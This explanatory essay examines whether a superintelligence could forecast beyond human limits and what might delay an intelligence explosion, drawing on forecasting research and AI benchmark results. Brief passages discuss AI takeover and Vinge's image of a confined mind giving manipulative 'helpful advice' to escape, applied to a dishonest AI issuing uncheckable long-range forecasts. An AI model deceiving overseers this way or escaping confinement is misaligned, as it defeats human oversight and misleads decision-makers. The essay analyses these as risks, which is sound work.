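# Could superintelligence remove the limits of forecasting, and what could delay or prevent an intelligence explosion?

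## What an intelligence explosion is, and what makes parts of the future hard to forecast

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

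"Superintelligence" is the modern word for roughly what Good had in mind, but it now implies a higher standard. Good compared his machine with one clever person, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses large organisations of people as the comparison. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in nearly every field. It might be produced by recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more.

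AI could reach superintelligence gradually over many decades without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could stop well short of superintelligence. There is also no agreed threshold for what counts as an explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the yardstick of years of progress compressed into months. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, don't set a speed because they consider any cut-off fairly arbitrary.

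### Three feedback loops

Good wrote of one machine designing the next. Davidson and colleagues break that process into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and every other input to AI systems except computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by taking over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

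The loops run at very different speeds. A loop's generation time is how long it takes to go around once, and software has the shortest. Its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months; improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. Chip technology takes many months. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but new chips make little difference until there are many of them. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. Chip production is slowest because a new factory takes years to build. All these times might shrink during an explosion, as AI finds faster ways to train models and build factories.

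Software will probably also be the first of the three that AI can run without people. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect whatever data they need by watching their own staff do it. Chip designers tend to pass on their skills through apprenticeship, outside the AI companies, so there is less data to train AI on. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most other areas of AI.

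An intelligence explosion could take more than one form. A software intelligence explosion would run on the first loop alone, using existing hardware, and it has the greatest potential to be sudden. If better software is not enough to cause an explosion, adding better chip designs might be, and if that is still not enough, adding robot-built factories might be.

### Delay, cap and defeat

An obstacle can delay an intelligence explosion, so that it starts later or runs more slowly. It can also cap the explosion, so that progress stops at a lower level, or prevent it entirely.

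Training time can delay an intelligence explosion. If each generation of models needs a three-month training run, ten generations take two and a half years, however good the researchers are.

Physical limits cap how far an intelligence explosion could go. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much each feedback loop could raise "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with the savings from better algorithms. They estimate that software improvements could multiply it about ten-trillion-fold before reaching their limit. Better chip technology could multiply it by about a million more, and expanding chip production on Earth by about another hundred thousand. In recent years, each thousandfold gain has produced roughly one jump in ability of the size that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. At that rate, software alone could produce about four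 more such jumps. The estimates are rough, and the rate may not hold, but someone who thinks the limit is two jumps can still expect an explosion, only a smaller one. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually levels off in an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point AI research would start to do so.

It is harder to define what would count as preventing an intelligence explosion. Progress speeds up when AI first takes over a line of research, then slows down again if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve. Davidson and colleagues point out that the first speed-up, from replacing human researchers with AI, might be large enough to count as an explosion even if nothing accelerates afterwards.

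Whether an obstacle delays or prevents an intelligence explosion also depends on which kind of explosion is meant. If the software loop turns out to be too weak, there will be no software explosion, but the chip loops could still bring on a broader one some years later. The obstacles Chan and colleagues list are diminishing returns, limits on compute (computing power) and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. An obstacle's effect can also depend on its strength. A shortage of compute for experiments might delay the software loop by a few months, or stop it altogether if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

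### Forecasts, scores and horizons

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a collection of passages from the paper. Nobody did, but that doesn't necessarily make it a bad forecast, because "more probable than not" allows for the other outcome.

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day does not refute it, but a long run of such forecasts can reveal a lot about how good they are if there is a fair way to score them. Brier (1950) proposed a scoring method in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while working at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what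 they believed.

The version in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, takes the gap between each forecast and the outcome, squares it, and averages the results. An event that happened counts as 1 and an event that did not counts as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Here N is the number of forecasts. Say a forecaster gives a 75% chance of snow on one day and 92% on the next, and it snows on both. The squared gaps are 0.25² = 0.0625 and 0.08² = 0.0064, and the average is about 0.034. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula also counts the matching error on "no snow", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double.)

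Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when q equals p, and announcing any other number makes the expected score worse. The second term remains even for an honest forecaster, and shrinks only if the forecaster learns something that moves p towards 0 or 1.

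A low score can overstate a forecaster's skill. Someone who predicts "no rain" every day in a desert will score very well, so it is more useful to compare forecasters with someone who always gives the long-run average. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Saying "30%" each time would have scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so the forecaster knew something about which days would be wet.

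That comparison also defines a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast remains better than quoting the long-run average. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) studied weather forecasts made from many simulations run side by side. They define the horizon as the lead time at which those forecasts stop being more accurate than forecasts based on the usual spread of weather in the climate record.

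How far ahead forecasts can reach depends on the question, even within one subject. The US National Academies put the limit for detailed weather forecasts from the state of the atmosphere alone at about two weeks, an estimate that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and some of them show skill well beyond two weeks. The scale of the question matters, because it is easier to predict whether next month will be warmer than usual across a region than whether it will rain in one town on the 23rd.

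### Five sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a well-known account of why foresight fails in human affairs. He argued that managers and officials who claim authority based on social science need law-like predictions that social science cannot supply. His earlier paper *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) had already called the hope of scientific explanation in the social sciences "bound to fail", and *After Virtue* adds the reasons. *Secular Stories Part 3*, The North American Anglican's guide to the book, explains the four sources of "systematic unpredictability" that MacIntyre found in human life.

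Conceptual innovation is one thing that makes parts of the future hard to forecast. The usual example is the wheel. Nobody could have predicted its invention, because a prediction would have to say what a wheel is, and whoever could say that would have invented it. Historians may be able to explain the invention afterwards, but as Dallas Baptist University's teaching outline *After Virtue, 3rd edition* points out, being explicable in retrospect does not make something predictable. I. J. Good had run into the same difficulty. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

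People also struggle to forecast their own undecided choices. Someone deciding between two job offers cannot forecast which she will take, because working out the answer is the same as deciding. A close friend might guess correctly. But the job seeker's choice affects what other people do, and their choices affect her, so the uncertainty spreads from individuals to groups.

Strategic interaction, which MacIntyre calls the game-theoretic character of social life, also makes the future hard to forecast. A footballer taking a penalty wants to shoot where the goalkeeper will not dive, and the goalkeeper wants to dive where the ball will go. Each has a reason to study and mislead the other, and will want to drop any pattern the other spots.

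MacIntyre's remaining source of unpredictability is pure contingency, meaning small accidents with large effects. For example, a bus breaks down, which no sensible account of a hiring decision would have included, and a candidate misses the interview. Somebody else gets the job and keeps it for twenty years.

MacIntyre was writing about people, so physical chaos has to be listed separately. In weather forecasting, a tiny error in measuring today's air grows until the forecast is no longer useful. Small things matter a great deal in both chaos and contingency, but the contingency example involved a bus that nobody had taken into account. A weather forecaster can have the right variables and very good equations and still go wrong because no measurement is exact.

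Undecided choices and strategic play can be grouped together because both involve agents who can react, including to forecasts of their own actions. That leaves four kinds of factors that are hard to forecast: chaotic systems, future discoveries, agents who react, and events missing from the model.

Much remains predictable, as MacIntyre acknowledges. The Dallas Baptist University outline gives as examples the things people schedule, statistical regularities, and the ordinary causal workings of nature and society. An insurer can estimate the number of road accidents next year quite closely without knowing who will have one. MacIntyre considers both the ability to plan and predict and the freedom to defy expectations essential to a good human life.

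### Ignorance that would go away, and ignorance that would stay

Two people can be equally unsure for different reasons. One might be guessing the number of coins in a jar, while the other is guessing whether a particular radioactive atom will decay in the next hour. The first person can find the answer by counting the coins. On the standard understanding of physics, no measurement made beforehand could tell the second person whether the atom will decay, so the best possible forecast is still a probability. In terms of the Brier score, more work reduces p(1 − p) to zero for the jar but does not change it for the atom.

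The line is much harder to draw for social events. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) distinguishes unpredictability that better knowledge or methods could overcome in principle, even if this were hardly feasible, from unpredictability that no such improvement could overcome. Lohse doubts that social life contains the second kind and rejects three arguments for it, including one that appeals to chaos.

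One of Lohse's examples shows how computing power can substitute for insight. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two types of resident live on a grid, and each is content unless too many neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. Random arrangements turn into separate neighbourhoods, which is surprising given such a mild preference. The only way to get from the rule to the final map is to run the model step by step, but a computer can do that much faster than real families move house, so it can show the pattern in advance. Some philosophers have denied that this is prediction. Lohse replies that much of what scientists call prediction would then not count as prediction either, which seems right.

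Lohse and MacIntyre could both be right, because they mostly discuss different kinds of prediction. By successful prediction Lohse means roughly forecasting how a social system will develop, with some probability. He adds that nobody in his field expects to say exactly what an organisation will do on a given day. MacIntyre's examples are mostly exact predictions, such as a particular invention or decision. It may be possible to forecast broad patterns far ahead but particular events only a short time ahead.

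A record of failed human forecasts does not show which kind of ignorance caused the failures. Good may have got the date wrong because he thought too little about the computers of 1965, a mistake a more careful forecaster could have avoided. Or the date may have depended on discoveries that nobody at the time could have described, in which case it is an open question whether any forecaster, however intelligent, would have done better.

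## The argument that a superintelligence would settle what human forecasters cannot

An intelligence explosion could produce a forecaster far better than Good or anyone else, and people could then leave hard questions about the far future for it to answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes and rejects a more general version of this argument. In that version, a superintelligence might have goals its makers did not intend and take over, in which case no other preparation would matter. Or it might do what people want, and then it could solve the remaining problems. On that reasoning, the only work worth doing now would be on the AI's goals.

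Deferral means leaving a question or decision to a future, more capable AI. For questions about the future, the argument for deferral has five premises:

1. Forecasting skill rises with intelligence, so a superintelligence would forecast much better than people do.
2. People are far below the ceiling, so there is a lot of room for a better forecaster to improve on them.
3. People can often control what they cannot predict, and a superintelligence could control more.
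4. The intelligence explosion will come before the decisions that need the forecasts.
5. People could recognise the good forecasts and would trust them enough to act on them.

If all five hold, today's hardest questions about the future can wait.

Control can make up for some failures of prediction, as when a city that cannot predict which winter will bring a flood builds a barrier. But nothing makes up for a forecast that arrives after the decision, or one that nobody believes. The argument's premises can also hold for one decision and fail for another, so it makes more sense to ask which questions can wait for a superintelligence than whether all of them can.

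### The limits argument

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) responds to two writers who doubt that there is much room for improvement over human ability. Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) both argued that the world's complexity limits how much anyone can predict, and therefore how intelligent anything can usefully be.

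Lawrence's version, which Sotala quotes at length, starts from the idea that good decisions depend on predicting the outcome of each option. The world is too complicated to simulate exactly, so every forecaster must use a simplified model, and the simplifications introduce errors. Those errors build up as the forecast reaches further ahead, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Once the errors dominate, more computing power does not help, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence compares this to machining metal, where even the best tools can't achieve infinite precision.

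Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a forecast grows exponentially, doubling with each extra month of useful foresight. A thousand times more computing would then add about ten months, and a million times more would add about twenty. A forecaster with a billion times the computing of today's best team would see only about two and a half years further.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, which also uses a lot of energy and sends signals slowly. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level human biology allows.

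He also cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people in the United States. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of a group who were all in the top 1% for ability. In the top quarter, 32% earned doctorates, compared with 20% in the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population. The share who gained tenure at a leading US university was 3% in the top quarter and 0.4% in the bottom. Greater ability evidently continues to bring advantages at the top of the human range. But doctorates and tenure measure academic success, which may not carry over to forecasting events such as elections.

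### What forecasting tournaments add

Sotala's more direct evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union or North Korea launching a new kind of missile. The organisers called the best of them superforecasters. At the end of the first year, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants. Brier scores here range from 0 to 2, lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.5. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, but the questions changed from year to year, so the drop doesn't show precisely how much they improved.

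Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than other participants were 100 days before. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting and had many questions to answer, so Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. That counts against the idea that the effort required must grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, at least over this range.

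Sotala suggests several ways an AI could do better still. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, though nobody yet knew how to combine many different kinds of knowledge in one flexible simulation. An AI could also investigate many parts of a question at once and share what it learned between them. Human teams already get some of this benefit. In the tournament's first year, teams scored between 0.05 and 0.10 better than individuals with similar training, even though team members had to read much of the same material separately.

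Small refinements can also make forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters thought carefully about whether a chance was 3% or 4%, and their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 5%. This suggests that their fine distinctions reflected real information.

This is good evidence that most people forecast much less accurately than is possible on questions about the next year or so, but it is much weaker evidence about the next fifty years. The superforecasters may have done well by collecting information that anyone careful enough could have found. Once a forecaster has most of that information, further improvement depends on how much is left to find, which the tournament could not measure.

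*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, reports an attempt to measure such diminishing returns in chess. The experimenters had the program Stockfish play 100 games against itself, stopping each after 20 moves. They then had it choose the next move in each game repeatedly, examining more positions each time. They compared these choices with its three best moves from a search of about 17 billion positions. Stockfish was about as likely to choose one of those moves after examining 8 million positions as after examining a billion. Beyond roughly half a million positions, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

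The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. The chess results don't support so strong a claim, because the reference moves came from Stockfish itself. They show that one program gained little by searching further, but not that it was close to perfect play. The paper also mentions that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so a better method beat a program that further searching had barely improved. Small gains can also matter a lot in competition. The paper estimates that a player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

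### What research on expertise adds

The other part of Sotala's case comes from research on human experts, some of which counts against his argument. Experts build mental models of how situations work and improve them by making predictions and seeing what happens. Without that feedback, people can practise for decades and hardly improve.

Sotala draws on a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts perform. The good performers included weather forecasters, chess masters and insurance analysts, and the bad ones included clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster does much the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out.

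Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it deserves trust only where there are stable links between the clues an expert can see and what happens next, and where the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback, as in firefighting. They thought it deserved almost no trust in long-term political forecasting, citing an earlier study by Tetlock in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

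Kahneman and Klein blamed failed political forecasts more on the subject than on the experts. They imagined that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could say how. A better theory of politics would not have helped a forecaster in 1870, because it could not have predicted the sex of children not yet conceived.

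Sotala replies that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Software can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. Subjects that look unpredictable today might become predictable for a forecaster with more data and better theories.

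That reply is fair and probably applies to much of social life. But better theory has not removed the limit of about two weeks on detailed weather forecasts. So human forecasts may be far less accurate than they could be on many questions, yet already close to the best possible accuracy on some of those people care about most.

Sotala's conclusion does not depend on long-range foresight. He thinks an AI cannot make one plan that covers every possibility, but could still react to events faster and better than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without working out the whole game from the first move. In his 2016 preprint, he wrote that an AI takeover within days or weeks remained plausible. The abstract of the revised journal manuscript leaves that out and says only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence".

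In the revision, Sotala also treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve one's goals. This definition makes a more intelligent agent a better predictor, but only of what its own actions will achieve. Someone can know which treatment gives a patient the best chance without knowing whether the patient will be alive in ten years. An AI could therefore become very powerful and still be unable to answer many of the questions people had been waiting for it to answer.

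### Vinge's wall across the future

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that creating greater-than-human intelligence would make the future harder to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argues that it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first because their job was to imagine in detail what technology would do. When they tried to look past this point, they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

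Vinge argues from evolution. Natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that could run those experiments faster still would leave people in roughly the position other animals are in now. A chimpanzee, for example, cannot predict what a city council will decide, even about the forest the chimpanzee lives in.

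This is very close to the reason for thinking a superintelligence would forecast well. Vinge's claim is about what people can foresee, so it is compatible with the argument for deferring to the AI's forecasts. A superintelligence might understand the world of 1993 far better than anyone who lived in it, but it would have to forecast a world that contained superintelligences, which could be harder to predict than ours. The future would become more predictable overall only if forecasters improved faster than events grew more complicated.

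A plan to wait for superintelligence also relies on a forecast about what happens beyond Vinge's wall. It assumes that the AI will be helpful, that people will still make the decisions, and that there will be enough time to ask. If human models of the future stop working at that point, they can't support these assumptions either.

Vinge wrote of an opaque wall across the future, but he still made several predictions about what lay behind it, including that nobody would be able to keep a superintelligence safely confined. It is more reasonable to read his claim as a warning that detailed forecasts will fail than as a reason to make none.

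### Decisions that come too early

Whether to leave work to later AI also depends on timing, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed account of what can wait. They think deferring often makes sense. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little point in spending more now to search for drugs by hand. They also expect nanotechnology to come late enough that most preparation for it can wait, but they want a few people to develop expertise in case it affects something more urgent.

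Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI may be able to spread persuasive falsehoods before it can help governments deal with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. A later superintelligence could not easily undo the takeover, because it would be under the same group's control.

Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already negotiating norms on autonomous weapons, and those norms may influence how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. A superintelligence arriving in 2035 might give excellent advice on dividing the solar system's resources, but governments might already have settled the rules.

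Institutions and people take time to change as well. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a better forecast does not necessarily make the negotiators trust one another sooner. Politicians and company directors usually hold their posts for years, so most of the people in charge during an intelligence explosion will already have been in charge when it began. They will rely heavily on what they already know.

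Some agreements are only possible while nobody knows who will benefit most. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever country develops it first. They suppose that each country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Both options give an average share of 20%, but the first 20% matters more than the last. If, for example, the value of a share equals its square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

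Once one country has won, it has little reason to share. An accurate forecast of the winner would have much the same effect, because the likely winner would no longer want the deal. Countries that wait until the future is clearer therefore lose the chance to make this kind of agreement.

An intelligence explosion would also make decisions arise sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century of progress after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, one of the decision-makers, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had only a day to decide. So even if superintelligence arrives before a decision due in 2040, it may bring that decision forward to 2036 and add a dozen others that nobody had planned for.

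Sometimes people can delay the decision instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, which would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to govern space. But people would have to negotiate that agreement first, so delaying the decision also takes preparation.

### Checking a fifty-year forecast

Suppose the AI arrives in time and predicts that a policy will lead to disaster in 2076. The government has to decide whether to believe it. Testing the forecast by waiting would take fifty years and defeat its purpose.

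MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an AI could earn trust through its record. It would make many forecasts that people could check, perhaps beating the best human forecasters, and solve hard problems in fields where answers can be verified, such as mathematics. They think this trust "could even generalise" to questions that are harder to check.

A forecasting record has to be fairly long to be convincing. If a superintelligence correctly gives each of a series of events an 80% chance and a rival gives each one 60%, an event that happens favours the superintelligence by only 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33 to 1. An event that doesn't happen favours the rival by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 to 1. On average, it takes about 33 independent events for the record to favour the superintelligence by 20 to 1. That many results are easy to collect from questions about the next month, but fifty-year questions will produce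 none before 2076.

So the record would have to consist of short-range forecasts, and skill at those may not carry over to long-range ones. A weather service's excellent record for tomorrow doesn't show that it can predict the weather on a particular day next spring. The Kahneman and Klein conditions apply to machines as well, and an AI that has had quick, clear feedback on a million monthly forecasts would still have had none on its fifty-year forecasts.

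A partial substitute would be to train an AI only on material from before 1976 and ask it to predict 2026. Developers would have to exclude every trace of later events, or the AI might be remembering them instead of forecasting. The century since 1926 also contains only two non-overlapping fifty-year periods to test, and the world may work differently over the next fifty years than it did in either.

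People could also check the early stages of a long forecast. If a forecast predicts that something visible in 2030 will lead to a disaster in 2076, the absence of that thing in 2030 is a good reason to doubt the forecast. Seeing it may prove little, because forecasts with very different endings can share the same early stages. For example, two forecasts of a country's population in 2076 might differ enormously but agree closely on the number of adults in 2040, because nearly all of those adults are already alive.

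People could also check the reasoning behind a forecast. Sotala describes how the superforecaster Bill Flack approached the question of whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find the poison polonium. Polonium decays quickly, so Flack first found out whether scientists could still detect it after several years. He then listed the ways it might have got into the body. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or somebody might have contaminated the body later to make Israel look guilty. Anyone can check each of these steps without trusting Flack.

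An AI could set out its reasoning in the same way, which would help people find false facts and bad arithmetic. They would find it much harder to notice a possibility the AI had left out. They might also be unable to understand the reasoning. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years. If the gap between people and a superintelligence were that wide, giving the reviewers more time would not be enough.

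The AI might also be dishonest. Vinge imagined being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than he did. Over the years, such a prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. A false fifty-year forecast would suit this purpose well, because nobody could catch the lie for decades. A perfect record on short-range questions would not rule out such a lie, since a dishonest forecaster would want that record too.

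Good forecasts might also go unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared politics. Leaders may take a superintelligence's advice only when they like it. If they act on a warning and the disaster never happens, nobody will know for certain whether the warning was right.

A government could still act cautiously on a long-range forecast, starting with steps that it can reverse and that make sense for other reasons. But success with short-range forecasts would not by itself justify the confidence needed for a large and permanent decision.

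### Waiting, preparing, or both

An example with invented numbers shows how much these problems matter. A government faces a decision in five years that could go badly wrong. There is a 40% chance that superintelligence will arrive by then, and if it does, its forecasts and advice will remove 60% of the expected loss. Waiting therefore removes 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the expected loss. Preparing now, with ordinary human planning, removes 30%.

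On these numbers, preparing is better than waiting, even though the superintelligence would be twice as useful if it came. Waiting would be better only if the chance of arrival were above 50%, because at 50% it would remove 0.5 × 60% = 30%, the same as preparing. If something slowed AI progress, such as a chip shortage, and halved the chance of arrival to 20%, waiting would remove only 12%, while preparing would still remove 30%.

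Doubts about trust reduce the value of waiting in the same way. If the government would follow good advice only half the time, waiting removes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% even without a delay. With the delay as well, it removes 6%.

However, the government can prepare now and still ask the superintelligence if one arrives. How much doing both adds depends on how far the two kinds of help overlap. The superintelligence might remove 60% of the loss left after the preparations. Or the preparations might deal only with problems it would have solved anyway, and so matter only if it doesn't arrive. The table gives the share of the expected loss that each choice removes, assuming the government follows the advice.

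| Choice | 40% chance of arrival | 20% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 24% | 12% |
| Prepare now | 30% | 30% |
| Do both, complete overlap | 42% | 36% |
| Do both, AI removes 60% of what is left | 46.8% | 38.4% |

Even with complete overlap, preparing adds 18 percentage points to what waiting would achieve, and 24 after the delay. But the example leaves out the cost of preparing. If the preparations cost more than those 18 points are worth, the government would do better to wait. Searching for drugs by hand could be such a case, since it is expensive and later AI might soon make most of the results redundant. Negotiating a treaty costs far less, and it may be impossible later.

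## How well AI systems forecast now

The argument for deferral assumes that forecasting skill rises with intelligence. Sotala defended this assumption in 2016 with evidence from comparisons between people. AI systems now make enough forecasts to test it directly. In 2024 and early 2025, top human forecasters were usually well ahead of AI systems. By summer 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

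### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data, as Epoch AI points out. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years ahead.

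The Institute turns Brier scores (the version that runs from 0 to 1) into an index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The Institute also adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Harford (2026) gives the standings as of September in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The last column of the table converts each index back into an approximate Brier score.

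| Forecaster | Brier Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| General public | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| AI models without special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

Harford explains that someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list, if all of them then happened. That score is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

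The leading specialised system in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards what is out of date or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and decides on a final number. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters, which means that two equally accurate sets of forecasts would often differ by at least that much by chance. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters. The Institute thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

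AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026 and took a little longer on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April but trailed by 75.6 to 76.6 by August. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, but their score fell by almost five points because harder questions had entered the pool and shifted the scale.

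The human forecasts all came from 39 superforecasters in July 2024, so they could not change afterwards. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, and the AI systems answered different questions. The Institute adjusts for difficulty to try to make the scores comparable, but it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. The Institute has promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

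### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus has more recent scores for human forecasters. Its *FutureEval* describes a series of tournaments, one every four months, in which developers enter forecasting bots and ten experienced forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another.

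On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is 100 × ln(b ÷ p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal performance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
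| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26 the shortfall is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. The scores got worse for most of a year and then improved sharply, though some of that movement is noise because each season had only about a hundred questions.

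Metaculus also broke down the spring result by type of question. The bots did slightly better than the Pros on numerical questions (+3.47), but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and on the only nine multiple-choice questions (−5.02). The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

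Newer models account for only part of the improvement. Metaculus also runs a simple bot on each of many models, with the same prompt and a news search, and compares their scores. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, barely ahead of the much older o3 at 8.5. The margins of error overlap, so the order may be luck, but there is no sign of a large jump with each generation. One of these simple bots, using OpenAI's o1, won the whole tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Developers seem to have gained a lot from the searching, checking and combining they built around the models.

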